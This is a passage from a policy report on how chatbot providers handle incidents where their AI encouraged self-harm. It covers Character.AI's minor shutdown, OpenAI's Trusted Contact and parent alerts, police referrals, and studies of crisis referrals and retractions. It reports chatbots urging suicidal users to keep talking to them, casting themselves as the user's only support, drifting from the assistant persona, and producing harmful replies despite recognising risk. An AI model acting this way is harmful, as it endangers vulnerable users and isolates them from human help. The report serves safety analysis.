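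Character.AI's approach was the most careful of the four in this respect, but it let teenagers keep talking for nearly four more weeks to chatbots that the company had decided they should not be using. To reduce that risk, a provider should immediately block replies that encourage self-harm and stop the chatbot from sending unprompted messages to anyone who has received such a reply, while giving users time to end their conversations. If it can't block those replies reliably, it should close the chat at once and put more effort into supporting people afterwards.

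The notice should come from the company, not the character, and give the date, the reason and what will happen to the user's chats. A message in which the character announces its own death could be very frightening to a 13-year-old, and a language model prompted to say goodbye might produce a message pleading with the user to stay. The reason matters because a teenager who hears only that the rules have changed may blame himself or his parents, and he won't learn that the replies he received might have been harmful.

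A falling daily limit gives people a chance to get used to the change while they can still talk about it. Character.AI's starting limit of two hours was generous for an occasional user but a sharp cut for someone who had been chatting all evening. A provider knows how much each person uses the app, so it could set the first limit accordingly. It could also use that information, along with any earlier signs of suicidal ideation, to decide whom to offer human support before the last day. A link to a list of helplines is better than nothing, but a grieving user may worry that whoever answers will laugh at them. The company could brief the helplines in advance so their staff know why teenagers are calling about a chatbot.

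Users should also be able to keep a copy of their chats. Many will want one for the same reason people keep letters, and it may be the only evidence of an incident. As with a copy meant for a doctor, the provider should leave out any messages that encouraged self-harm unless the user asks for them. A user could load the file into another app and rebuild the same companion, as some Soulmate users tried to do. A company could prevent that only by keeping people's own words from them, which would be worse.

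*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), which the company published on 2 December, names Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as the winning bidder for the app. Adults' accounts and chat histories would move to the new owner so that adults could carry on as before, but under-18s' accounts and associated data would not be transferred. A Delaware court is due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December, and Character.AI expects to complete it around the end of the month.

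Keeping children's private conversations away from a new owner is sensible. Attorneys general from 42 states had objected to an unrestricted transfer of chat histories and wanted the buyer to honor Character.AI's original privacy promises. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that the histories belong to about 21 million American accounts, more than 2 million of them minors'. But those minors would presumably lose their characters, stories and old chats, and the announcement does not explain what will happen to the data left behind. If the company deletes it, a family that discovers an incident next year may have no evidence to take to court.

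When Character.AI filed for bankruptcy, it reminded users in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that they could export their data or delete their accounts, and linked to a page of support resources. The notice was reasonable for adults whose service was continuing. Minors need a separate message, with a date and a working export link, while their accounts still exist.

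## ChatGPT's Trusted Contact: alerting someone the user chose

Unlike Character.AI's restrictions, which limited what teenagers could do with a chatbot, OpenAI's Trusted Contact feature is meant to bring in another person during a crisis. An adult who uses ChatGPT can name someone for OpenAI to alert if the user seems to be at serious risk of suicide. OpenAI mentioned the idea in August 2025, on the day Adam Raine's parents sued the company, and released the feature in May 2026.

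### From a message to an alert

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that the user enters one adult's details in the settings, and that person has a week to accept the invitation. Once they accept, automated monitoring looks for signs that the user may be talking about self-harm in a way that suggests serious danger. If it finds any, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. A small team of trained reviewers then decides whether to send an alert. OpenAI aims to complete this review in under an hour.

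The contact gets a short message by email, text, WhatsApp or in the app. The sample message in OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* says that the user discussed suicide in a way that may indicate a serious safety concern, and asks the contact to reach out. It quotes nothing from the chat. OpenAI's guide *Being someone's trusted contact* advises the contact to ask plainly about suicide, avoid guilt and judgment, and call emergency services if the danger is immediate.

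The warning to the user is the best part of the design. According to OpenAI, reviewers see a conversation for this purpose only after ChatGPT has told the user that it may notify the contact. A user in distress can then call the contact before any alert arrives, and a user who was only writing a story can at least explain that to the contact beforehand.

An hour is a long time in an emergency, and the contact may be asleep. OpenAI states that the feature is not an emergency service. It is better suited to someone going through a bad few weeks, whose friend can come over that evening, than to someone in immediate danger.

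### What the contact doesn't learn

OpenAI's launch post and help pages describe the trigger only in terms of what the user writes. They don't list a harmful reply from ChatGPT as a reason for an alert, and the sample message doesn't mention ChatGPT's replies. Most people whom a chatbot encourages to die will have written about suicide themselves, so an alert may go out anyway, but the contact wouldn't learn from it that ChatGPT had made things worse.

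A contact who knew that ChatGPT had urged the user to keep writing to it, as it did with Viktoria, could ask the user to stay off ChatGPT for the night instead of unknowingly leaving them alone with it. The contact would also have some idea why the user was reluctant to talk.

A provider that checks only the user's messages will also miss some incidents. If someone writes vaguely about having made a decision and ChatGPT praises their courage, the reply may be a clearer warning sign than the message. The provider could run a classifier on its chatbot's replies and send such conversations to the same reviewers. The reviewers could then also record the incident and start an investigation like the one whose result Viktoria's family never heard.

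OpenAI would need the user's consent to tell the contact about ChatGPT's harmful reply, because the user agreed to an alert with no details of the chat. It could ask for this consent when the user sets up the feature. One extra sentence in the alert would be enough to say that ChatGPT had given a harmful reply and that the company was investigating. OpenAI should tell the user first, since it is their conversation.

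### A feature that is hard to find

In NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026), the reporter Rhitu Chatterjee found that ChatGPT had never mentioned the feature to her, her editor or several other users. A colleague who had never used the app created an account and saw no mention of it either. When Chatterjee asked the voice version about the feature, it suggested that she was thinking of another app, and it acknowledged the feature only after she insisted that it belonged to ChatGPT.

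OpenAI told NPR that Trusted Contact didn't yet work with voice, and that ChatGPT "may" suggest setting it up when someone types about suicidal thoughts and serious distress. That is a bad time to set it up, because the contact still has to accept and a person in crisis may not want to go through the settings. Holly Wilcox, who directs the Center for Suicide Prevention at Johns Hopkins, told NPR that it would be ideal to offer the feature to all users before any emergency. OpenAI could do this when someone creates an account, much as a doctor's office asks new patients for an emergency contact.

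The psychologist Ursula Whiteside tried the setup and found it fairly simple, though she thought it might be harder for someone who was very upset. In focus groups held by the suicide prevention charity she runs, people with suicidal thoughts and survivors of attempts had asked for something like this, which they could arrange while thinking clearly. These participants already attend peer support groups, so they are probably more willing than most to involve others. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, pointed out that people seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden. She doubted a chatbot's suggestion would overcome that belief, but still saw the feature as another chance for human support.

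OpenAI told NPR there had been "good adoption" but gave no numbers. Adoption affects how hard the one-hour target is to meet, as well as how many people the feature reaches. If 1 in 100 of the roughly 1.2 million people who show explicit suicidal signs each week had named a contact, and each needed one review, the team would have 12,000 cases a week, or about 71 an hour, day and night.

### Choosing the wrong person

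Trusted Contact has unusually strong consent, because the user picks the contact and the contact agrees. A false alarm usually leads to an awkward phone call, but it can also reveal to the contact that the user has been talking about suicide.

The risk is greater when the contact is abusive. A controlling partner could insist on being the contact, learn from an alert when their victim was most vulnerable, and use the alert in a custody dispute. The user can remove the contact, but OpenAI's *Adding and managing a trusted contact* says that the person removed is notified. Switching to someone else also requires removing the first contact. OpenAI presumably doesn't want people to believe they will still receive alerts after being removed, but a victim of abuse needs a way to stop the alerts quietly. A private setting that blocked alerts while leaving the contact's name in place would solve this.

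### Alerts to parents

Teenagers can't use Trusted Contact, but a parent can link their ChatGPT account to a teenager's and receive alerts, which are on by default. OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT* describes a similar process, in which software flags the teenager's prompts and trained reviewers look for acute distress. Parents can't read the conversations.

The case for alerting parents is strong. Juliana Peralta's mother was just down the hallway, and Adam Raine's parents allege that ChatGPT advised him against confiding in his mother. An alert can reach a parent even if the teenager follows such advice. OpenAI accepts in *Introducing parental controls* (2025) that it will sometimes raise a false alarm, and argues that this is better than staying silent. That is reasonable when the parent is kind, because a mistaken alert may lead to a tense evening and some lost privacy, while a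 missed one could leave a child alone with a plan for self-harm.

A teenager's consent is weaker than an adult's. The teenager has to accept the link with a parent and can end it later, but the parent is told if the teenager ends it, and some parents will make the link a condition of using ChatGPT. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* notes that no parent is alerted when a teenager has no linked parent. Some of these teenagers may have the parents least able to help.

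Common Sense Media also tested whether the alerts arrive. According to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026), child and adolescent psychiatrists had judged in advance that 251 of the 450 prompts called for crisis resources. The prompts triggered only two alerts, and neither was repeated as the conversations continued. In separate tests on more than a dozen newly linked accounts, conversations about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating went on for up to an hour without any alert.

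OpenAI objected that much of the testing took place before its family controls had fully launched, and that linking accounts can take several hours because OpenAI checks the parent's identity. It has committed to sending alerts within an hour once accounts are linked. Common Sense Media replied that some of its accounts had been linked for more than three hours. The 450 prompts don't give a true miss rate, since a teenager may need a helpline number long before a parent needs an alert. The alerts also seemed to depend partly on an account's history, which a test account lacks. But a new user can be in danger on the first day, so a system that needs weeks of history would miss some of the people it is meant to protect.

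Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens* reports that an earlier test, in November 2025, found waits of 24 hours or more even after explicit messages about suicide. One expert it quotes wanted to know how many chats OpenAI flags each day, how many people review them and how long they spend on each. Those figures would show whether the one-hour promise is realistic.

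OpenAI's identity checks protect teenagers from strangers who pretend to be their parents, but they don't help a teenager whose real parent is violent or who is in despair because of what happens at home. An alert could lead to punishment, and the teenager might then lose the only place where they had described the abuse. Reviewers may be able to see this danger in the conversation, and should then contact a child protection service or another safe adult instead of the parent. OpenAI's help page doesn't describe this option. A law that required providers to contact a guardian would need the same exception.

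### Calling the police

Emergency services can reach someone who has named no contact and has no linked parent, and they can break down a door. No friend or parent can match that when a person has already acted on a plan, so there is a real case for calling emergency services without consent if someone's life is in immediate danger.

In August 2025, OpenAI said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police because of the "uniquely private nature of ChatGPT interactions". Within weeks, it changed its position on minors. Chief executive Sam Altman wrote that if a user under 18 had suicidal thoughts, the company would try to contact the parents and, if it couldn't reach them, would contact the authorities in cases of imminent harm, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI announces measures to protect teens using ChatGPT*. At the end of September, OpenAI was still working out when and how to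 do this.

In its fullest later policy statement, from April 2026, OpenAI commits to notifying the police of imminent and credible threats to other people. For self-harm, it lists crisis resources, alerts to parents and the then-forthcoming Trusted Contact, but doesn't mention calling the police. The published policy for suicidal adults therefore seems unchanged. OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). OpenAI gave no breakdown, so it's unclear whether any concerned self-harm. Its first regular safety report, due in early 2027, could clarify this.

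Sending the police to everyone who shows suicidal signs would be a serious mistake. OpenAI estimates that 1.2 million people a week show such signs. Altman has suggested that as many as 1,500 people a week may talk to ChatGPT about suicide before taking their own lives, according to ConsumerAffairs' *ChatGPT says it may start alerting authorities when suicide is mentioned*. If his guess is right, the police would make about 800 visits for each person who went on to die. Human review would greatly reduce that number, but most visits would still go to people who were not about to die, many of whom would have needed a different kind of help.

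Facebook has tried something similar on a large scale. In 2017 it began using software to find posts and live videos that suggested suicidal intent, and its staff could ask local emergency services to check on the person. Chief executive Mark Zuckerberg wrote in November 2018 that the company had helped first responders reach about 3,500 people in the previous year. This is good evidence that a technology company can get help to people quickly, but poor evidence that the visits did more good than harm, because it doesn't show how many of the 3,500 were in danger or what happened to them afterwards.

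Natasha Singer reviewed several police reports on these checks for the *New York Times* (*In Screening for Suicide Risk, Facebook Takes On Tricky Public Health Role*, 2018) and found mixed results. In Ohio, police took a woman to hospital for an evaluation even though she told them she wasn't suicidal. She may have needed it, but someone referred by mistake could go through the same thing and, in the United States, might also be billed for it.

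Some police visits are fatal. In the *Washington Post*'s database of fatal police shootings in the United States, about a fifth of the people killed had known signs of mental illness. The database covers every kind of encounter, so it doesn't measure the danger of welfare checks, but it is a reason to prefer a mental health crisis team where one exists. A chatbot company may also have only a billing address or a rough location, so officers could go to the wrong home. And someone could type a suicidal message under another person's name to get armed police sent to that person's door.

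Providers should therefore call emergency services only as a last resort, when a reviewer has read the conversation and believes that someone is about to die or has already begun an attempt. If it is safe, a trained person should first try to reach the user.

### Whether alerts make people hide suicidal thoughts

The main objection to all these alerts is that people will stop confiding in a chatbot if it might tell someone. Research on therapy suggests the worry is justified. For *"It is never okay to talk about suicide"*, Blanchard and Farber (2020) asked 66 therapy clients why they had hidden suicidal thoughts from their therapists. Seventy percent feared practical consequences outside therapy, above all being sent to hospital against their will. Nearly half said they would be more honest only if that threat were reduced or controlled.

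Ford and colleagues (1997) found a smaller effect in an experiment with 562 California high school students, who listened to recordings of a doctor's visit. When the doctor promised complete confidentiality, 72% said they would return for another visit, compared with 62% when the doctor explained its limits. The students were imagining a visit, and neither study involved chatbots. Still, a ten-point drop matters, even though most students who heard the limits said they would return.

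The fear in Blanchard and Farber's study was mostly of losing control, which is a much stronger argument against police visits than against a message to a friend the user has chosen. Whiteside's focus groups wanted that kind of message. Anyone who dislikes the idea can leave Trusted Contact off, so it should do little to discourage people from talking to ChatGPT.

The drawback of that protection is that people who hide their thoughts from everyone are also the least likely to name a contact. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who confided her suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend, and who died by suicide. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* points out that a human therapist would have had to report the danger, but Rottenberg hadn't told hers.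 We can't tell from her case whether an automatic alert would have brought her parents to her in time or led her to keep quiet with ChatGPT too.

ChatGPT should explain plainly who might be alerted and when, rather than keep the alerts secret. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media told Futurism that ChatGPT assures teenagers it won't tell anyone about their conversations. If a parent then receives an alert, the teenager will have good reason to stop trusting the chatbot, and perhaps the parent too.

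OpenAI could measure the effect on users' openness better than anyone outside the company. It could prompt users to set up Trusted Contact in some regions before others, then check whether users there became less likely to mention suicidal thoughts. Independent researchers would have to oversee the work, because fewer such messages could mean that people felt better or that they had stopped telling ChatGPT how they felt.

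## Crisis resources in the conversation: what experiments show

A user with no trusted contact or linked parent gets only the help that appears in the chat, usually a helpline number. Chatbots have become much better at giving one. In spring 2023, Campbell, Babb and colleagues asked three chatbots about a suicidal friend, and only one named the 988 line (*An Examination of Generative AI Response to Suicide Inquires*, 2025). By September 2026, nearly every chatbot recommended specific help as soon as a user mentioned suicide. Two studies from October 2026 looked at what happens later in the conversation.

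### When the user says no

In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) ran 2,550 scripted conversations, 150 with each of 17 chatbots from eight companies. A simulated user opened each conversation by expressing a passive wish to be dead, active thoughts of suicide or an intention to act. Whenever the chatbot recommended a person or service outside the conversation, the simulated user declined, up to ten times, with lines such as "No thanks, I'd rather keep talking to you." The simulated user then changed the subject to medieval history so that the researchers could see whether the chatbot would return to the referral.

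One language model checked each reply for a referral, and the result determined the script's next line. Another model coded what else the replies contained. A member of the team coded 100 replies without seeing the second model's answers, and the person and the model agreed on about 91% of judgments.

In all but eight conversations, the chatbot's first reply referred the user to outside help. Eight of the 17 chatbots stopped recommending it after the user's first refusal at least half the time. Claude Opus 5.5 almost always did, while Gemini 3.7 Flash continued through an average of 9.94 out of ten refusals.

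| Chatbot | Still referring after ten refusals | Asked about safety after a refusal | Asked about barriers to help | Referred again after the topic change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99.3% | 2.0% | 2.1% | 99.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 66.0% | 97.0% | 1.6% | 89.3% |
| ChatGPT's default model | 0.0% | 98.4% | 0.8% | 34.0% |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.0% | 79.9% | 12.2% | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 76.0% |

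(The first and last columns are shares of conversations, and the middle two are shares of replies after a refusal.)

How persistently a chatbot repeats a crisis referral is, on its own, a poor measure of care. Gemini 3.7 Flash kept repeating its referral but hardly ever asked whether the user was safe. Claude Opus 5.5 always asked, and it repeated the referral in three-quarters of conversations after the subject changed. However, chatbots that stopped referring sooner were also more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support (the correlation between persistence and this behavior was −0.80). When the user declined a list of crisis lines, Claude Opus 5 replied, "Okay. I'm here, and I'm not going anywhere." That reply may be comforting, but it also makes it easier for the user to talk to nobody else.

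Of 8,818 chatbot replies that urged the user to seek outside help, only 2% asked what was stopping them. Chatbots also tend to give up early, and the newer version persisted less in all five product lines that Nepal and colleagues tested in two versions. In OpenAI's two lines, persistence fell by about half.

The simulated user had no age, history or reasons, and refused in the same words whatever the chatbot wrote. No reply could have persuaded it, so the experiment tested what chatbots try but not whether it works. The experiment also used the models without the extra instructions and safety software that consumer apps may add. None of the scripts began with the chatbot encouraging self-harm. A real user who had just received such encouragement might refuse the chatbot's referral more firmly, or might be frightened enough to accept it.

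### Recognising a crisis and making it worse

Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, gave their simulated users much more detailed lives. The team, from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority and the research organisation FAR.AI, wrote six characters, including two teenagers and an elderly widow. A language model played each one at two stages of a crisis, first with suicidal ideation but no specific plan, then with an explicit plan. The researchers collected 960 conversations of 20 turns each with Replika, three Character.AI characters (a best friend, a therapist and a bullying cheerleader), Grok 4.3, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, all through the products' public interfaces.

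Another model, GPT-5.4, rated how serious the user's risk was at every turn and judged whether the chatbot had recognised it. It also checked each reply for nine harmful behaviours and seven protective ones. Liao and colleagues counted a conversation as "high-intensity harm" if it contained at least five instances of harmful behaviour.

Character.AI's therapist character reached that level in 92.5% of conversations, its bully in 86.7% and its best friend in 85.0%. Grok reached it in 82.5% and Replika in 76.7%. The rates were much lower for Gemini (35.8%), GPT-5.5 (16.7%) and Claude Sonnet 5 (10.0%), though the last two still produced at least one harmful behaviour in nearly half of their conversations.

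The most important result for a provider is that Grok gave harmful replies even when it recognised the danger. The judge scored Grok as fully recognising the user's risk in 85% of conversations, a higher rate than for any companion app. In the 60 conversations at the planning stage, it recognised the risk in 70% and reached high-intensity harm in all of them. So in at least 42 conversations, Grok recognised that the user was planning suicide and still produced repeated harmful behaviour. Across the four general-purpose chatbots, recognition was only weakly associated with fewer harmful replies (a correlation of −0.165).

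A provider that checks only whether its chatbot noticed the risk, or whether a helpline number appears in the conversation, would therefore pass many conversations that it should investigate. The two studies also rank chatbots differently, so counting referrals can't replace reading what else the chatbot wrote. Claude Sonnet 5 urged outside help in 20% of its replies after a refusal, less than half as often as Gemini 3.1 Pro, but it had the lowest rate of high-intensity harm in the Singapore tests, well below Gemini's.

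Of the nine harmful behaviours, those that Liao and colleagues call escalation come closest to encouraging self-harm: glorifying suicide, moving the user towards action, or giving methods. Many of the others, such as minimising distress or taking the place of professional care, would not count as encouragement. At least one escalation behaviour appeared in 170 of the 240 companion-app conversations at the planning stage (71%). Even the best-friend character produced twice as many harmful behaviours when the user had a plan as when they didn't.

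These rates need some caution. Most of the six experts who reviewed the definitions agreed with them, but the published validation doesn't compare the judge's verdicts with human readings of the transcripts. The judge comes from the same company as GPT-5.5, and it may flag more harm just because the user's words are more explicit. Three characters, one of them a bully, can't represent the tens of millions on Character.AI. Simulated users also stay for all 20 turns, while a real person might leave after two. *Beyond Simulations* (2026), an audit of 20,000 real conversations with a mental health chatbot, found much lower failure rates in real use than in test sets. The tests are good evidence that these products can encourage suicide in an ordinary-looking conversation, but the rates are weak evidence of how often this happens.

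### Whether people use the help

Callers to crisis lines tend to report feeling less suicidal by the end of the call, though most of that evidence has no comparison group. Getting people to call is the bigger problem. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025), based on a survey of 53 people who had turned to AI in a mental health crisis and interviews with 16 experts, cites earlier research in which few people used hotlines that were shown without any connection to their situation. It recommends that chatbots help users connect with other people and become ready to reach out.

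The best-known experiment on how to offer crisis resources in a conversation predates ChatGPT. *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment* (Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock, 2019) studied users of Koko, an anonymous app where people help one another through stressful situations. Koko randomly assigned 39,450 new users to two groups. Its software, with help from human moderators, identified 1,580 of them as possibly in crisis, and all 1,580 saw a list of crisis services.

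Users in the control group then carried on as usual. The app asked the others to be honest about how likely they were to try the services, and only 22% answered "very likely". The rest saw a menu of common reasons for not getting in touch. Tapping one brought up a reply of two or three sentences that treated the worry as reasonable before answering it. Users who feared a visit from the police, for example, learned that this happens in fewer than 1% of cases.

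Several hours later, Koko asked whether they had used any of the services. Among the 652 people who replied, 48.9% of those offered the extra exchange had used at least one, compared with 39.8% of the control group. That is about one additional person for every 11 who received it. If everyone who didn't reply had used none of the services, the figures would be 20.5% and 16.1%, or one additional person in 23.

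That result is encouraging for a few automatic sentences, but it is tentative. Nearly 59% of participants never answered the follow-up, and people at high risk were slightly less likely to answer. Participants reported their own use of crisis resources, and the trial didn't measure whether using them helped. Morris is a co-founder of Koko, which sells safety services to social networks. The trial also can't separate the effect of the messages from the effect of being asked the question.

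A later Dutch trial makes that last doubt more serious. *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline* (Van der Burgt, 2024) reports on 1,222 visitors to the national helpline's website who had severe suicidal thoughts and were not very likely to call. They were randomised into two groups, and 772 finished the trial. Everyone chose their main reason for not wanting to talk to a counsellor. Half then read a message tailored to that reason, with quotations from counsellors and someone who had sought help, and half read standard advice. At the end, 33.1% of the tailored-message group clicked through to the helpline, compared with 35.7% of the standard-advice group, a difference that chance could easily explain. Those who read the tailored message did rate themselves slightly more likely to make contact later.

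Both Dutch groups answered the question about barriers, so the control group had already received part of what Koko tested. The question alone may produce most of the effect. About a third of each group clicked through, while fewer than one in ten people who take the website's ordinary self-test go on to the page about contacting the helpline. But the participants had volunteered for a study and had a button in front of them, so the comparison is only suggestive. The Dutch trial also measured immediate clicks, whereas Koko's measured reported use hours later.

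There is little other evidence. A 2026 scoping review, *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures*, found only three studies of messages sent to people whose online activity suggested they were at risk. Coppersmith, Bentley and colleagues (2024) adapted Koko's approach for real-time use in *Automated Real-Time Tool for Promoting Crisis Resource Use for Suicide Risk (ResourceBot)*, but their study covers only development and usability. Another trial, for American service members and veterans, is recruiting participants, according to MedPath's *Brief Interventions on Social Media to Reduce Suicide Risk (Intervention 3)*.

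Asking about barriers takes little effort and is unlikely to do harm, so providers have good reason to try it while better evidence comes in. The most common reason that Koko's reluctant users gave, "I just want to chat", is close to the first refusal in the script that Nepal and colleagues used. That refusal gave chatbots a very clear opportunity to mention crisis services that people can text.

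### Why a harmful reply leads to another

A chatbot could also try to correct itself, but this is harder once its own harmful message is part of the conversation it has to continue. If it has agreed that a plan made sense, more agreement is the natural continuation. Anthropic compares changing a model's direction at this point to steering a ship that is already moving.

Slower drift may be harder to notice. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) identified a direction in language models' internal activity that separates the usual helpful assistant from other characters a model can play. When emotionally vulnerable users confided in a model, its activity tended to move away from the assistant end of that direction. In one conversation, Qwen 3 32B presented itself as someone who would always listen, reinforced the user's isolation and missed a possible allusion to suicide. The textbook *Reinforcement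 Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) summarises an example from the same research in which the drift ended with a model encouraging suicidal ideation.

The researchers could reduce the drift with activation capping, in which software measures how assistant-like the model's internal activity is and pushes it back up whenever it falls below a threshold. With capping, Qwen still comforted the user but gently suggested connecting with other people. Only a company that runs the model itself can intervene this way, so many app companies would have to ask the model's builder to do it.

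### Whether models recover

Anthropic has tested recovery directly by having newer Claude models continue real conversations from the middle. Users had shared these conversations, which were about mental health struggles, suicide or self-harm, as feedback, and older Claude models had handled some of them badly. Claude Opus 4.5 replied appropriately 91% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 73% and the older Opus 4.1 36%. This large improvement suggests that training can teach recovery. But Anthropic doesn't report how many of the conversations contained encouragement to self-harm, and a reply could be appropriate without taking back what the chatbot said earlier.

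Models can also get worse again. Anthropic's system card for its 2026 models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports that replies about suicide and self-harm got worse in some ways, and that new instructions in the Claude app largely fixed this. A provider should therefore repeat recovery tests with every release.

*The Domestic Unprotected Zone* (2026) tested models on domestic abuse, not suicide, and challenged them after they had produced harmful answers. Every model acknowledged the harm in every case, across more than 6,000 prompts. This offers limited reassurance about recovery in conversations about suicide, because chatbots readily agree with criticism and a person who wants to die is unlikely to offer any. The correction also could not carry over to a new conversation with the same model.

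*Self-ReSET* (2026) describes a method that trains models to recover, without outside criticism, when their reasoning has started to go wrong. In one example, the model ends with a polite refusal. This would prevent some incidents, because the model corrects itself before the user sees an answer. After an incident, however, the user has already read the harmful message, and a good next reply doesn't make them forget it.

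### What a retraction needs to say

A retraction should identify the harmful statement, call it wrong and tell the user not to act on it. A vague apology for "any confusion" leaves the user to guess which part was a mistake, and someone who is suicidal may guess it was the part about getting help. Switching to kinder replies isn't enough, and neither is a partial correction like the one ChatGPT made to Viktoria.

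If a chatbot has told a user that his plan to harm himself makes sense, the retraction might read: "Earlier this chatbot told you that your plan made sense. That was wrong and dangerous. It was a fault in our software, and you didn't cause it. Please don't act on it. Are you in danger right now?" The retraction should not repeat any method or make claims that nobody has checked, such as that a safety team is reading the conversation.

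The sentence about fault matters because users tend to blame themselves. In interviews for *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), people who used chatbots for emotional support described feeling ashamed when a chatbot refused to discuss something. They preferred wording that attributed the limit to the system. One liked Replika's message that it was "still learning how to talk about this topic". After an incident, that wording would be evasive because it would present the chatbot's encouragement of self-harm as a gap in its learning.

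Clinicians should write the retraction in advance, and the app should display it outside the chatbot's messages. If the model writes its own retraction, the company is relying on a system that has just failed in the same conversation. A character that apologises tearfully might also draw the user closer to it, so a less intimate message from the company is better here.

No study seems to have tested whether a retraction undoes the effect of encouragement to die. Research on misinformation gives some reason to doubt it, since people often keep relying on a false claim after accepting a correction. So the company should retract the encouragement quickly, but it shouldn't treat the user as safe once they have read the retraction.

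### Ending the thread, clearing the memory or bringing in a person

If only one of the chatbot's replies was harmful, the provider can leave the conversation open. It can remove that reply from the text the model reads, keep it in the company's records, and have another model continue. OpenAI has similarly moved sensitive GPT-4o conversations to GPT-5, though *AI Craziness Mitigation Efforts* reports that users hated it. The app might avoid some of that anger by announcing the switch and explaining the reason.

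If the chatbot has repeatedly approved of suicide, or has drifted over many hours, the whole conversation is unsafe and the provider should end it. The same post relays advice from Steven Adler, the former OpenAI researcher who analysed Allan Brooks's chats, that providers nudge users into new conversations and keep support staff on call. But ending a conversation abruptly can hurt the user. A mental health professional interviewed for *Beyond the Single Turn* expected a hopeless person to take a refusal to mean "even the AI doesn't want to help me".

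Anthropic's rule for when Claude can end a conversation reflects a similar concern. Anthropic gave some Claude models this ability in case models have welfare worth protecting. According to Tech.co's *Claude AI Can Now Terminate Dangerous Interactions*, the company has told Claude not to use it when users might harm themselves or others. That is the right default for a chatbot acting alone. But a provider that closes a conversation after an incident should explain why and immediately open a new one, with the retraction and a way to reach a person at the top.

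The provider also needs to address the chatbot's memory, because companion apps and general chatbots may carry details from one conversation to the next. A new conversation could bring back the affectionate character that approved of the plan, or a note that the user finds the idea of death peaceful. The provider should clear whatever came from the harmful exchange but leave the chatbot a record that the user may be at risk. It also has to keep its own copy of what it clears, so that the reset doesn't destroy evidence of what happened.

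Starting a new conversation removes the drift that built up in the old one, but it does not fix the underlying fault. Al Nowatzki found this when his second Nomi companion behaved like the first. If a new conversation can produce the same harmful reply, the provider should move the user to a different model or suspend the chatbot's replies about suicide, with human help available, until it has found the cause.

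A trained person should take over whenever the user describes a plan, intends to act, has the means or has attempted suicide before. A clinician in *Beyond the Single Turn* described using these signs to judge how far to step up care. A person should also take over if the chatbot gave a method, even if the user now seems calm. A handover means connecting the user to someone who is ready to reply, ideally in the same window, because a phone number leaves the user to make the call, which is hard to do in a crisis. Most AI companies would need an agreement with a crisis service and enough money to pay for the extra staff.

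### When a helpline number feels like dismissal

A user who has just read a message telling her to die has good reason to resent a helpline number on the same screen. It can look as though the company wants to pass her on to someone else. *Beyond the Single Turn* reports similar reactions even among people whom a chatbot had only refused to help. One called the advice to see a doctor "infantilizing" because he already knew that doctors existed. Another avoided 988 because she feared the police and had felt intruded on when the service checked her location.

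The objection is strong against giving a phone number alone, but it doesn't justify leaving the number out. Among the people in Koko's control group who answered the follow-up, four in ten reported using something from a plain list. The professionals interviewed generally supported referrals, and one user who had been angry at ChatGPT for telling him to seek help later decided the advice was right. He lived ten minutes from a hospital and crisis centre, which made the advice much easier to follow.

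Placing the notice outside the chatbot's replies, as the Claude app does with its crisis banner, can reduce the distrust. Anthropic gets the listings from ThroughLine, which maintains a network of verified services in more than 170 countries. A banner like this still works if the model has stopped making referrals. After an incident, though, the banner should appear with the retraction.

The app should then ask one short question about what would make it hard to contact someone, and offer practical help with that difficulty. Providers can use Koko's figures to anticipate some of the answers.

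| Reason given by Koko users unlikely to seek help | Share | What a provider could offer |
|---|---|---|
| "I just want to chat" | 53.1% | A crisis service by text or web chat, opened from the app |
| "Don't want police called" | 42.5% | An accurate account of when that service contacts emergency responders |
| "Thoughts too intense" | 30.7% | Reassurance that crisis counsellors are used to hearing such thoughts |
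| "Don't trust professionals" | 19.7% | Help with writing to a friend, or a peer support line |
| "Don't have a phone" | 13.7% | A service that works in a browser |

The offers in the last column are suggestions, and Koko's trial did not test most of them. The first seems especially promising because users in both of Koko's groups reported using a text line more than three times as often as a suicide hotline. The answer about the police has to be accurate for the user's country, since someone who was promised that nobody would come may never ask for help again if the police arrive.

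All of this has to fit on a phone screen, and the user may be barely reading. The retraction and the question about immediate danger should come first, followed by a single button that connects the user to a person. The list of other services, the explanation of what went wrong and a way to complain to the company can go below that. The company should also ask whether it may get in touch later, because a user who closes the app without pressing anything may still want to hear from someone the next day.

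## Hospitals: telling patients about harm and apologising

Hospitals have far more practice than chatbot companies at telling people that the help they sought has hurt them. For a long time, many hospitals said as little as possible, often on legal advice. English law has required them to be open since 2014, and some American hospitals volunteer the facts and offer money.

### England's duty of candour

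The Care Quality Commission (CQC) regulates health and social care in England. Its *Background to the duty of candour* traces the legal duty partly to the parents of Robbie Powell, a ten-year-old who died in 1990. They took their case as far as the European Court of Human Rights and showed that care providers had no legal duty to tell a family what had happened.

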